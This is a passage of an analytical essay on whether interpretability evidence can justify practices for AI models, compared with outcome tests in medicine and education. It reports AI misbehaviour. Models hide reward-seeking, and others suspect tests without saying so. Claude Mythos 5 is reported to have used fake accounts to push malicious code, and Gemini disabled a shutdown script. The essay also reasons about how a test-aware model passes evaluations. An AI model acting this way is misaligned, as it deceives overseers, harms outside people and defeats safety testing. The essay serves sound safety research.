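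In a further check using steering, the team asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a line in the system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty, turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. This made the model give odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it could not have worked just by making the word "odd" more likely. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the set-up, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

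### Invented details

The descriptions contain many false statements. Given a passage about Korean royal records, the tool might name a source that the passage never mentions. The descriptions are right about the general subject more often than about names or quotations, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The auditors therefore looked for repeated themes. More training did not reduce the rate of false claims.

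These figures concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. An auditor wants claims about what the model believes or intends, which nobody can check that way. The rule about repeated themes may work for those claims too, but the evidence for it comes only from claims about the text. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of interpretability. Fluent English probably makes that risk worse because, unlike a sparse autoencoder feature, it doesn't look as if it needs interpreting.

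### Evaluation awareness

Safety tests are less informative if a model knows it is being tested, because it may behave differently in use. Researchers call this knowledge *evaluation awareness*. They can detect it when a model writes down its suspicion, but a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. When Opus 4.6 took a version of the blackmail test described earlier, it declined to blackmail the engineer and expressed no suspicion in its reasoning. But the autoencoder's description of the model's activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

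Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not directly verify such a reading, so they checked whether readings rose and fell when they should. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions showed awareness. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the share was 26%, compared with less than 1% of real conversations on Claude's website, according to the blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*. Rewriting the prompts to sound more realistic lowered the readings or left them unchanged on all eleven evaluations where the team tried it.

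The researchers also steered the model towards or away from a representation of being tested, and the tool's readings changed accordingly. This check is weaker than it looks, since the tool may only have detected the vector they had added.

The percentages are not estimates of how strongly the model believes it is in a test. If the tool wrongly reports awareness in a fraction *q* of descriptions, independently of one another, it will wrongly flag a fraction

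1 − (1 − *q*)⁵⁰

of transcripts. An error rate of one in 1,000 would flag about 5% of them, and one in 100 would flag about 40%. Sampling more tokens would raise the figures without any change in the model. The tool can also miss awareness that is plainly there. On the blackmail test it flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own words did, and even tokens right beside a written suspicion often produced no sign of it. The paper recommends using the readings only to compare one evaluation or condition with another.

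A dispute in 2026 shows why an absolute measure would be valuable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In one, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated. The answer matters to anyone relying on those models. Natural language autoencoders could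 contribute some evidence, but each model would need its own, and readings from two autoencoders might not be on the same scale.

### Why finding nothing does not clear a model

In each of these cases the internal evidence gave auditors a lead, either by pointing them to faulty data or by showing that a reassuring test result was weaker evidence than it seemed. A false lead wastes some of an auditor's time. Clearing a model is more demanding, because the auditor has to know how often the method would have found a problem if there had been one.

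Suppose there is a probability *p* that a model has a dangerous hidden aim, and a search would find it with probability *s*. If the search never raises a false alarm and finds nothing, the remaining probability is

*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*)

If *p* is 10% and the search finds nothing, the probability would fall to 1.1% for a search that catches 90% of such aims, but only to 8.2% for one that catches 20%. Nobody knows *s*, the share of such aims that a search would catch, for a real model.

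Tests on deliberately misaligned models give a rough guide to how useful internal evidence is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' auditing benchmark used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and to hide that it was doing so. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help auditors trace this behaviour to its cause, but the natural language autoencoder did.

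The autoencoder in that benchmark read a layer just before the model's midpoint, because earlier research had found the relevant feature there. When the team tried a layer two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions often mentioned particular quirks but not the idea that connected them. The autoencoder the paper evaluates for Opus 4.6 also reads a layer two-thirds of the way through. The best layer may differ between models, but an auditor who doesn't already know what is hidden cannot know which layer to read. Auditors also can't practically use the tool on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation.

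Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI, partly because researchers cannot prove that a model contains no deception. They might understand 99% of a model and still not know whether the remaining 1% is deceptive. Their methods also make errors that are hard to measure, and a capable model might learn to hide its intentions from them. Nanda was nearly as doubtful about tests of behaviour, since a good enough deceiver would pass them. He recommended combining several imperfect methods, including interpretability.

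The evidence on evaluation awareness supports him on both points. The tool detected suspicion that never appeared in the model's text, and it missed some that did. Combining methods helps to the extent that they miss different things, so an internal method can be worth including even if it is not very reliable. Passing them all does not show that a model is safe.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

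Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses dangers from the company's own models, including the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. It rates this risk "low", up from "very low" in the previous report, as *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, points out.

One of the report's main claims is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour across the board and is unknown to Anthropic. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment of the new ones each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with training designed to produce misalignment and an examination of the models' actual training each make it "somewhat unlikely". None of these four grounds supports "very unlikely" by itself, so the argument depends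 on combining them. But a single problem could weaken more than one. If models had recognised their tests, this would undermine both the new assessment and some of the favourable experience with earlier models. The report lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

The argument makes no separate claim about interpretability. Interpretability evidence would fit most naturally in the alignment assessment, where Anthropic used natural language autoencoders for Opus 4.6. That assessment is one of four grounds for one claim, and the argument makes separate claims about capabilities, monitoring and other safeguards. Internal evidence could therefore affect the overall rating only as one part of the alignment assessment.

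METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the misalignment section in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

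If a model's risk is low because its capabilities are limited, that is a reason to release it, but the low risk will not carry over to a much more capable model. Evidence about the model's aims would hold for longer, but METR found that evidence inadequate. METR described its review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during the company's checks. For its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Opus 4.6, METR received other materials as well as the unredacted report, and it found that the evidence was generally presented clearly.

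### Probes with published error rates

Using probes to look for misuse is a more modest application of internal evidence, and developers have tested it more directly. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe that reads them needs little extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, describes earlier research in which probes detected high-stakes interactions and deceptive intent, often sooner and with less computation than classifiers that read the text.

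The Google DeepMind team found that probes that worked on short prompts might not work in use. Existing probes had trouble when the harmful material was part of a very long input. The researchers designed probes that handled length better, but also had to train them on varied data before they worked well across long conversations and attempts to evade them. Pairing a probe with a language model that checks uncertain cases gave the best balance of accuracy and cost. Google used these findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini.

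In January 2026, Anthropic published a paper by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues describing a new version of the company's system for blocking dangerous requests. A probe that takes little computing power screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger set of classifiers. The system refused 0.05% of production traffic, which is close to its false-alarm rate if nearly all of that traffic was harmless. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system and found one high-risk vulnerability. The system used about a fortieth of the computing power of a baseline classifier that read every exchange.

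This evidence does not depend on what the probe's direction represents. The refusal rate would be the same even if the probe were responding to something its developers had never thought of. The two figures also measure the whole system in conditions like those of its use, so they are the kind of outcome test that Ghassemi and colleagues wanted for medical AI. They do not show how many attacks by real users got past the system, because nobody knows that number.

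Other tests of probes are harder to interpret. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes probes that watch for cyberattacks while a model works. A language model supplied the labels, so the probes' scores measure agreement with that model, including any mistakes it makes. The evaluation also excluded unlabelled stretches of text. If those were the hard cases, the probes would make more errors in use than in the test. The probes work for one model and one fixed policy, and it is still unknown whether they would work on other deployed systems.

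All these monitors look for people misusing a model. A model that tries to evade monitoring is a different problem, which the cyber-misuse paper leaves for future work. Its researchers are also interested in using probe scores as a training signal. Training on these scores could teach a model to behave better, or to produce activations that the probe doesn't recognise, and the scores could look equally good in both cases.

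## Whether a practice needs a known mechanism

A hospital can rely on the Swedish breast-screening trial without knowing what the AI system looked at, and Anthropic's filter would have the same refusal rate whatever its probe responded to. Researchers in education and medicine have argued for years about whether a practice ever needs a known mechanism. Nearly all want outcome tests, but they disagree about whether knowing the mechanism adds anything once a practice has passed one.

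### The argument for outcome tests alone

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, argues that brain research has nothing to offer teachers. His argument, put in terms that also fit medicine and AI, has four premises:

1. People adopt a practice for the sake of an outcome, such as children reading better.
2. A change inside the brain, body or model matters only if it affects that outcome.
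3. Nobody can reliably work out the outcome from the internal change, so somebody has to measure it.
4. Once somebody has measured the outcome properly, knowing the internal change adds nothing to the case for the practice.

If all four are true, only outcome tests can justify a practice.

Bowers thinks researchers often overlook the outcome. One wrote that brain imaging could measure "directly" whether training children's motor skills improves their reading. Bowers replies that the direct way to find out is to measure their reading. The brain changes whenever a child learns anything, so a scan showing a change cannot confirm that a lesson worked.

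A teacher cannot work out how to help a child just from a correct account of what is wrong inside the child's brain. Lessons could train the weak skill or build up other skills to compensate, and there is strong evidence that compensating works better for people with brain injuries. AI developers have the same choice if a representation of desperation makes a model cheat. They could suppress the representation, or leave it alone and tell the model not to cheat. Telling the model not to cheat greatly reduced cheating on the hacking exercises described earlier.

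Bowers argues against using brain scans to detect learning before it shows in performance. He says that many imaging results are unreliable, and that a method has failed if performance doesn't improve after a reasonable amount of teaching. Teaching for longer and testing again would be cheaper than scanning. Medical Xpress (2016) quotes him advising head teachers to avoid all methods "marketed on the basis of neuroscience" and look at randomised trials. The advice to avoid all such methods goes further than his argument, since misleading marketing doesn't make a method that does well in trials any worse.

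Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, apply similar reasoning to language models. They criticise a common way of deciding whether a model has beliefs, in which researchers list what beliefs do, such as fitting together and guiding behaviour, then look for an internal representation that does the same. But a different state could also match the list, such as what philosophers call acceptance. A lawyer might accept a client's innocence for the length of a trial without believing it. Acceptance varies with the practical stakes, while belief should vary with the evidence, so telling them apart requires changing both the stakes and the evidence and seeing what the model does. A probe trained on true and false sentences is too coarse to distinguish belief from acceptance.

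Behaviour can also show researchers what to look for inside. One of the paper's examples is about weakly electric fish, which sense objects through the electrical field they produce. Researchers had studied the fishes' responses by applying signals across the whole body. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that such broad signals were mainly communication, and that prey produced narrow ones. They then applied narrow signals and found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

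Friedman and Duede therefore want internal tools to be combined with *severe tests*, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. Researchers would vary a model's training, instructions, prompts and tools, and how much of the conversation it can see. This position is milder than Bowers's because it leaves a role for internal methods. Friedman and Duede accept its drawback, which is that good behaviour in one context does not guarantee good behaviour in another.

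### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known medical argument for testing outcomes comes from drugs that acted inside the body as doctors expected. A heart attack can leave a person with extra heartbeats, which sometimes develop into a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so doctors expected them to prevent sudden deaths.

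The Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* summarises the trial's final report, which covers 1,498 patients who received one of these two drugs or a placebo. The investigators included only people whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, assigned them at random, and followed them for an average of ten months.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
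|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

NEJM Journal Watch (1991) calls the difference in total deaths highly significant. It amounts to about one extra death for every 21 people treated.

The investigators had confirmed in each patient that the drugs reduced the extra beats, but the assumption that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths was wrong. A developer who shows that a prompt lowers a model's "desperate" reading is in a similar position, because the reading could fall without the work improving.

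Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were about equally common in the two groups, so watching for these milder problems would not have given a doctor reason to stop the drugs either. The final report says that the mechanisms behind the extra deaths "remain unknown", but doctors could act on the result without knowing them. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that doctors should use neither drug for patients like these, even though both may suppress the extra beats at first.

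*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes an objection to the usual lesson by a scholar named Holman, who sees the case as an example of massive bias from drug-company sponsorship. He thinks it gives insufficient grounds for preferring statistical evidence to mechanistic evidence. If commercial interests made the mechanism look more convincing than it was, the case is weaker evidence against mechanistic reasoning done well. But this gives little reassurance about AI, where much of the evidence about the insides of models comes from companies that sell them.

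### When mechanistic reasoning is good enough

Jeremy Howick, a philosopher of medicine, uses the heart drugs as a central example. In *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, Howick (2011) defines mechanistic reasoning as a chain of inferences from a treatment, through the relevant mechanisms, to an outcome that matters to patients. A true description of one mechanism is not yet evidence that a treatment works, because the rest of the chain may be missing. *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* adds that the chain must rest on evidence about the mechanisms, not just on a story that people find compelling.

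Howick sees two general problems. Researchers often miss some of the mechanisms a drug activates because the body is so complex, and even known mechanisms can respond unpredictably. He cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat.

He still thinks mechanistic reasoning can be enough when it meets two conditions. Researchers must have identified the mechanisms linking the treatment to the outcome and established how those mechanisms behave under treatment. They must also allow for the complexity of the mechanisms and the role of chance in how they work.

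Howick's example is a large goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland, that presses on the airway. Studies had shown that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe. Since a smaller obstruction makes breathing easier, he thinks doctors already had good reason to expect radiotherapy to help. Other researchers insisted on a trial, which found that radiotherapy did help. Howick wonders whether running that trial was ethical.

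But doctors reached this conclusion partly from earlier clinical studies, which had established that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is safe. Only one short, well-understood step remained. The step from "the 'calm' vector reduces cheating" to "a calming prompt produces better work" is much longer, and nobody understands it as well as doctors understand a blocked airway.

*The use of mechanistic reasoning in assessing coronavirus interventions* sets out more detailed conditions. Researchers should show that strengthening and weakening a mechanism both have measurable effects, and should show this at doses that could plausibly occur in the body. Sofroniew and colleagues met something like the first condition by steering towards and away from each emotion. Their steering experiments did not establish that the vectors matter at the strengths a prompt can produce, which the second condition would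 require.

### The argument that mechanisms are needed too

In 2007, the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson took the opposite side. Howick quotes their thesis: "To establish causal claims, scientists need the mutual support of mechanisms and dependencies." A *dependency* means that the outcome differs when the cause is present, which is the kind of evidence a trial provides. They argued that a correlation without a plausible mechanism is probably spurious. For example, places with more storks may have more births, but there is no plausible way for storks to cause births.

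They also cited the case of Ignaz Semmelweis, who in the nineteenth century had evidence that antiseptic procedures would prevent fatal fevers after childbirth. Other doctors rejected his evidence, arguably because no germ theory existed to explain it. Howick draws the opposite lesson from the case, because mothers and babies died while doctors waited for an explanation. He adds that people used aspirin for a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and that general anaesthesia is still not well understood.

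A strict reading of the thesis would have ruled out aspirin. Williamson told Howick he had meant only that scientists need evidence that some mechanism links the cause to the effect, and that a randomised trial could provide it. Howick replies that this comes close to conceding that the trial is sufficient. On either reading, the thesis does not support citing an internal finding instead of an outcome test, because Russo and Williamson asked for both.

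Their argument is more persuasive when the outcome test is a single, noisy one, because evidence about the mechanism should then affect what people believe even after the test. In an invented example, 5% of proposed prompting tricks work, and a test detects 80% of those that work and wrongly approves 5% of those that don't. A trick that passes has only a 46% chance of working. If good evidence about the model's internals had raised the starting probability to 14%, passing the same test would raise it to about 72%.

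In 2000, an investigator randomly divided the records of 3,393 people who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996, and had someone pray for one group. That group had significantly shorter fevers and hospital stays, even though these had ended years before the prayers. Most people would reject this result because no known mechanism lets a cause work backwards in time. *Evaluating the UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's position* describes a similar debate over whether the implausibility of homeopathy should count against trials that favour it.

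Howick thinks one can reject the prayer result without appealing to mechanisms. The differences were tiny, the investigator may not have chosen those outcomes in advance, and death rates in the two groups were similar. If the effect were real, it would keep appearing in good trials. This reply is fair when a test is easy to repeat, as it is for a prompt, but less helpful when each test is a long training run.

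Hormone replacement therapy shows that two kinds of evidence can also agree and both be wrong. Observational studies found that women who took hormones were less likely to die of heart disease than women who did not. Researchers also had a plausible mechanism, in which oestrogen lowers fats in the blood and reduces clotting. In 2002, a randomised trial suggested that the treatment made women more likely to die of heart disease and stroke, though some researchers argue that it may still protect women in their fifties. In the earlier data, women who did not take hormones were also more likely to be murdered, which suggested that the two groups differed in ways unrelated to the treatment.

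### The replies to Bowers

Bowers's critics in education make a more modest case for internal evidence than Russo and Williamson do. Howard-Jones and colleagues, in *The principles and practices of educational neuroscience* (2016), argue that psychological and neural explanations "complement rather than compete with each other". They reason that if neuroscience can improve psychology, and psychology can improve teaching, then neuroscience can improve teaching.

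Bowers (2016), in *Psychology not Educational Neuroscience is the way forward for improving educational outcomes*, replies that this does not follow, because neuroscience might improve only the parts of psychology that have nothing to do with teaching. He is right about the logic, so the dispute depends on examples. He finds that in those he examines, behavioural research had usually suggested the same teaching method first.

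Gabrieli (2016), in *The Promise of Educational Neuroscience*, accepts that the outcomes that matter in education are behavioural. He mainly argues that brain measures can help predict which pupils will benefit from a method. In one study of struggling readers aged 8 to 12, tests of reading and related skills at the start of the school year accounted for 65% of the variation in how well they could sound out made-up words at the end of the year. Brain measures accounted for 57%, and the two together for 81%. Schools could use such predictions to offer children a different method before the usual one fails them.

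The evidence for these predictions is weaker than it sounds. Bowers points out that, of 72 imaging studies that Gabrieli and two colleagues reviewed, 61 only matched brain measures to outcomes the researchers already knew. With few participants and many brain measures to choose from, a close match is easy to find. Only one study made predictions about a separate group of people, and it was not about education. On this point, both men are in effect asking for the predictions to be checked against what happens to new pupils.

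Bowers also rejects the comparison with medicine. Knowledge of the brain has led to drugs, which act on the brain, but he sees no reason it should lead to better lessons, which act through behaviour. His argument counts against deriving advice about polite prompts from emotion vectors. It counts much less against steering a model or deleting one of its modules, because those methods act on the same parts the finding describes. They still have to beat simpler methods, and in *AxBench* prompting controlled models better than steering did.

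### Choosing what to test

Both sides can agree that knowing the mechanism helps people decide what to test. Gabrieli proposes a pipeline in which basic research suggests new methods, small trials test them, and schools adopt those that work. A research team that can run 20 trials should expect one success if 5% of its ideas work, but nearly three if internal evidence lets it pick ideas with a 14% chance of working.

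In AI, however, many useful ideas came from trying things out. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, give the example of adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt, which improves a model's answers to mathematics problems. Researchers discovered this by experimenting with prompts, not by looking inside models. Evidence from inside a model is least useful where ideas are easy to test, because people can test them all. It is more useful for choosing between expensive changes to training.

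### Carrying a result to new conditions

An outcome test shows what happened to the people or models in it, and the result may not hold elsewhere. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, give the example of a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that provided extra food, health care and advice to mothers. Severe malnutrition among children aged 6 to 24 months fell by at least a third. A similar project in Bangladesh had little effect. Families there often replaced a child's normal meals with the food and gave the rest to other people. The project also aimed its advice at mothers, but men did the shopping and mothers-in-law often ran the household.

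Russo and Williamson thought that a known mechanism makes it easier to apply a result to other people, because the same mechanism probably operates in many of them. This works well in some cases. Aspirin helps people whose stroke came from a blocked artery, but may harm those whose stroke came from a burst one. Doctors can tell the two apart with a scan, so they can use the mechanism to judge which patients the trial results apply to.

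Knowing a mechanism can also help people predict that a result will not carry over. The arthritis drug benoxaprofen did well in trials on people aged 18 to 65, then killed some elderly patients. The liver breaks down the drug, and frail elderly people have weaker livers, so Howick and colleagues think doctors should have suspected the danger.

Using a mechanism to show that a result *will* hold in a new group is harder, because researchers have to study that group to know that the mechanism works the same way there. If they learn enough to be sure, they no longer need the original study. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the *extrapolator's circle*.

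Steel's solution is to compare only the stages of a mechanism that are most likely to differ. For example, aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould, causes liver cancer in rats but is much less dangerous to mice, whose bodies neutralise it very well. Studies of human metabolism showed that people resemble rats in this respect, so rats are the better guide to the human risk. Howick and colleagues object that the human studies make the rat studies redundant.

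That seems too strong. The human studies measured how people process the poison, not whether it gives them cancer, and nobody could ethically run an experiment to find out. Researchers got evidence from rats that they could not get from people. AI developers have a similar problem with catastrophic behaviour. They can provoke it in a model built for the purpose, but they cannot safely wait for it to appear in a released one.

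### Models that recognise a test

Holtzman and Tan say that one advantage of language models is that they "do not suffer from observer effects". This assumption causes the most trouble for outcome tests of AI. A patient's heart does not work better because the patient is in a trial, but a model may recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Friedman and Duede mention this possibility briefly and leave open how to design tests that allow for it.

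The effect on a test can be severe. Suppose a dangerous model recognises a test with probability *r* and then always behaves well. If it does not recognise the test, it misbehaves with probability *m*. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests is

(1 − (1 − *r*)*m*)ⁿ

If *m* is 0.5 and the model recognises 90% of tests, it has about a 5% chance of passing 60 of them. If it recognises 99%, the chance rises to 74%, and developers would need about 600 tests to bring it back down to 5%. If it recognises all of them, no number of tests will catch it. Real tests are less effective than this because they resemble one another, so a model that recognises one will probably recognise the next.

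The best reason for wanting evidence from inside a model is that the model may recognise when it is being tested. But by itself, this shows that the tests are inadequate, not that developers can do without them. A test the model recognises is not a proper outcome test, because it differs from real use in the respect that matters most. It is not a severe test either, because a dangerous model would pass it. The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic.

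Developers then need to know whether the more realistic test has worked. They may not be able to judge this from behaviour, because a model can suspect it is being tested without saying so. Internal evidence can help, as it did in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Developers can use it to judge how much to trust the outcome test.

Releasing a model on internal evidence alone would require much more. Researchers check their detectors on models they have deliberately trained to misbehave. To rely on a detector's finding that a new model is safe, they would have to know that misbehaviour that arose by accident looks the same inside a model as misbehaviour they trained into it. This is the extrapolator's circle again, and Steel's solution is of limited use here because nobody yet knows at which stages the two kinds of model are most likely to differ.

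Acting cautiously on internal evidence alone is easier to defend. If a delay does harm *c*, releasing a dangerous model does harm *D*, and the delay would prevent that release, then the delay is worthwhile whenever the probability of danger is above *c*/*D*. When a disaster would be a thousand times as bad as the delay, a probability above 0.1% is enough. But by the same arithmetic, people could use any frightening story to justify stopping a release, unless someone can say how probable the danger is. For an alarming internal reading, the best available estimate is based on how often similar readings were correct for models whose behaviour researchers already knew. This checks the detector against outcomes, which is possible even though nobody has an adequate outcome test of the model itself.

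### Where the two sides part

Neither side disputes that a practice exists for the sake of its outcome, or offers a mechanism as a general substitute for measuring it. Howick, who mostly defends trials, comes closest to doing so with the goitre. The real disagreement is over Bowers's last premise, that once somebody has measured the outcome properly, knowing the mechanism adds nothing. In symbols, the premise is

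P(*B* | *T*, *M*) = P(*B* | *T*)

where *B* means that the practice brings a benefit in use, *T* is the result of the outcome test and *M* is what people know about the mechanism.

The equation holds if the test is large enough and matches the conditions of use in every way that affects the result. Bowers can nearly take this for granted, because a trial in ordinary classrooms closely resembles ordinary teaching. Friedman and Duede try to make it true by testing in many contexts and making no claims about the rest. Russo and Williamson would deny the equation, since they think the mechanism is what gives people a reason to expect the same result elsewhere. Howick and colleagues allow exceptions but think people rarely understand mechanisms well enough to provide them.

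Behavioural tests can be an unreliable guide to how a model will act in use if the model may recognise tests, because the test and the use can then differ in a way that behaviour does not reveal. This is much less of a problem for a polite prompt, because users can try it on their own tasks with the model they actually use. If the work does not improve, the discovery of an emotion vector is no reason to think that it did.

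## Standards for moving from a finding to a practice

Nobody can run a full outcome test on every idea that comes out of an interpretability paper, and some ideas take so little effort to try that they don't need one. Since late 2025, researchers have proposed several standards for reporting, reviewing and judging work on the insides of models. Most of these would improve the findings, but fewer address how people then use the findings.

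### Disclosing assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want authors to state the conditions under which their experiments support a causal claim. Authors would state in the abstract whether the claim is causal and name the strategy behind it, then list their assumptions in a numbered section of the main text. They would test each core assumption, show how their conclusions change if it is false, or say what finding would count against it.

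One example is a 2023 paper by Kevin Wang and colleagues, which used activation patching to find a circuit in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The method relied on the assumption that patching doesn't switch on a parallel pathway, but the paper didn't state it. A year later, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that patching can change a model's behaviour through a direction that the behaviour doesn't normally depend on. If the first paper had stated the assumption, its reviewers could have asked for a test.

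To find out how common such gaps are, Lin and Liu first had one person classify ten deliberately chosen papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Eight fully or partly relied on a validation score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as if it established the causal claim. In a second audit, two people classified 30 papers. They again found no such section, and they counted between 19 and 26 papers that relied on validation scores in this way, depending on how the team settled disagreements.

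The second audit is weaker than its size suggests. The two coders read titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have seen a section on assumptions in the main text even if there was one. They also disagreed a lot. On how far a paper disclosed its assumptions, they gave the same answer for 57% of papers. Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for lucky agreement, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

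and came to 0.26, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 42% agreement. Lin and Liu accept that neither audit estimates how common the problem is across the field.

Disclosure would help most where researchers don't realise they are assuming something, such as that no backup path exists. It would have done little about the advice to be nice to chatbots. Even if the emotion-vector paper had listed every assumption behind its steering results, the step from steering to polite prompts, which other people added, would still have lacked evidence. Authors can also avoid the requirement by describing a result without causal language, or satisfy it with a standard list copied from paper to paper. Lin and Liu want reviewers to look out for such boilerplate.

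### Reviewing findings after publication

Peer review normally ends when a paper comes out, but problems often emerge later. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) starts from the two conflicting accounts of how small networks combine rearrangements, both of which had passed peer review. It points out that much of the checking now happens in social media threads, chat servers and private messages, where newcomers can't find it and it may disappear.

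One proposal is a public platform for replications, failed experiments and partial results that would not make a paper. Researchers would use this material to debate guidelines, such as running a method on a null model, and revise them as evidence arrived. The platform would also record what each claim depends on. If someone refuted an assumption, the platform would mark the claims that relied on it as doubtful and alert the people following those claims.

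These alerts could help anyone who has built something on a finding. A company whose safeguard assumed that calm makes models behave better would have wanted to know that Claude Mythos Preview showed the opposite. But a programmer who read the original advice in a newsletter would not be following the claim on a specialist platform. Claims that nobody finds interesting might also go unchecked, since checking them brings little prestige. Lan and colleagues hope to change that by letting reviewers build a public record of their contributions, much as programmers do.

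The platform has no users yet. Lan and colleagues leave open who would enforce the guidelines and how to check models too large to test exhaustively. They say people should not trust the system until it has been tried and refined in practice.

### Judging work by what it achieves

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) asks researchers to measure their progress on *proxy tasks*, which can be measured on today's models and are chosen because success would be evidence of progress towards a larger goal. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them largely by how accurately they reconstructed activations. It could lower the reconstruction error, but it didn't know how a given error affected the tool's usefulness. It learned more by trying sparse autoencoders on particular tasks, several of which went badly.

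The team also recommends starting with the simplest method. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems on a computer that was due to shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. Someone who had started with the activations might have found a "self-preservation" feature and drawn a more alarming conclusion. The simple explanation may not apply to every model, because another group found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

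Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), apply a similar standard to the practice itself. They rate work by how precisely it specifies an action and how well that action has been tested. Unvalidated practices often score high on precision and low on testing. In a checklist, they tell researchers to carry out the action themselves in a realistic setting, compare it with prompting and further training, and check that it doesn't damage the model's other abilities.

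Under the checklist, a decision counts as an action only if people would not have taken it without the finding. Encouraging a coding agent would not count for programmers who were already doing it. But researchers following the checklist must also propose concrete actions. If they do this and skip the testing, there will be more untested advice than before.

Comparing a method with simple baselines would show whether it works less well than a prompt, but not whether it causes harms that the task doesn't measure. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could get an excellent score and still miss a model that deceives strategically. *A Pragmatic Vision* tells researchers to keep asking how their task might differ from the real goal, and to test on different data. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that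 broadly supports this approach, says the approach doesn't explain how a researcher would notice that a task no longer reflected the goal.

### Whether this rewards metrics over understanding

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that improving a score is different from understanding a model, and that researchers will neglect understanding because scores are easier to see. Researchers who study activations take on extra work, then have to compete with people who don't. Only projects that beat a baseline will survive, whether or not anyone learned from them how the model works.

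Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that if developers don't know why a fix works, they won't know when it is about to stop working. He compares relying on such a fix to repairing software by changing vaguely relevant settings until the problem goes away. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post raises a separate worry about discoveries that nobody can plan, asking readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them.

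Google DeepMind replies that a proxy task can measure understanding directly. For example, researchers can give a model a hidden goal and ask colleagues who don't know the goal to find it. They can also predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model acting deceptively, then test that change. The team agrees that some people should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

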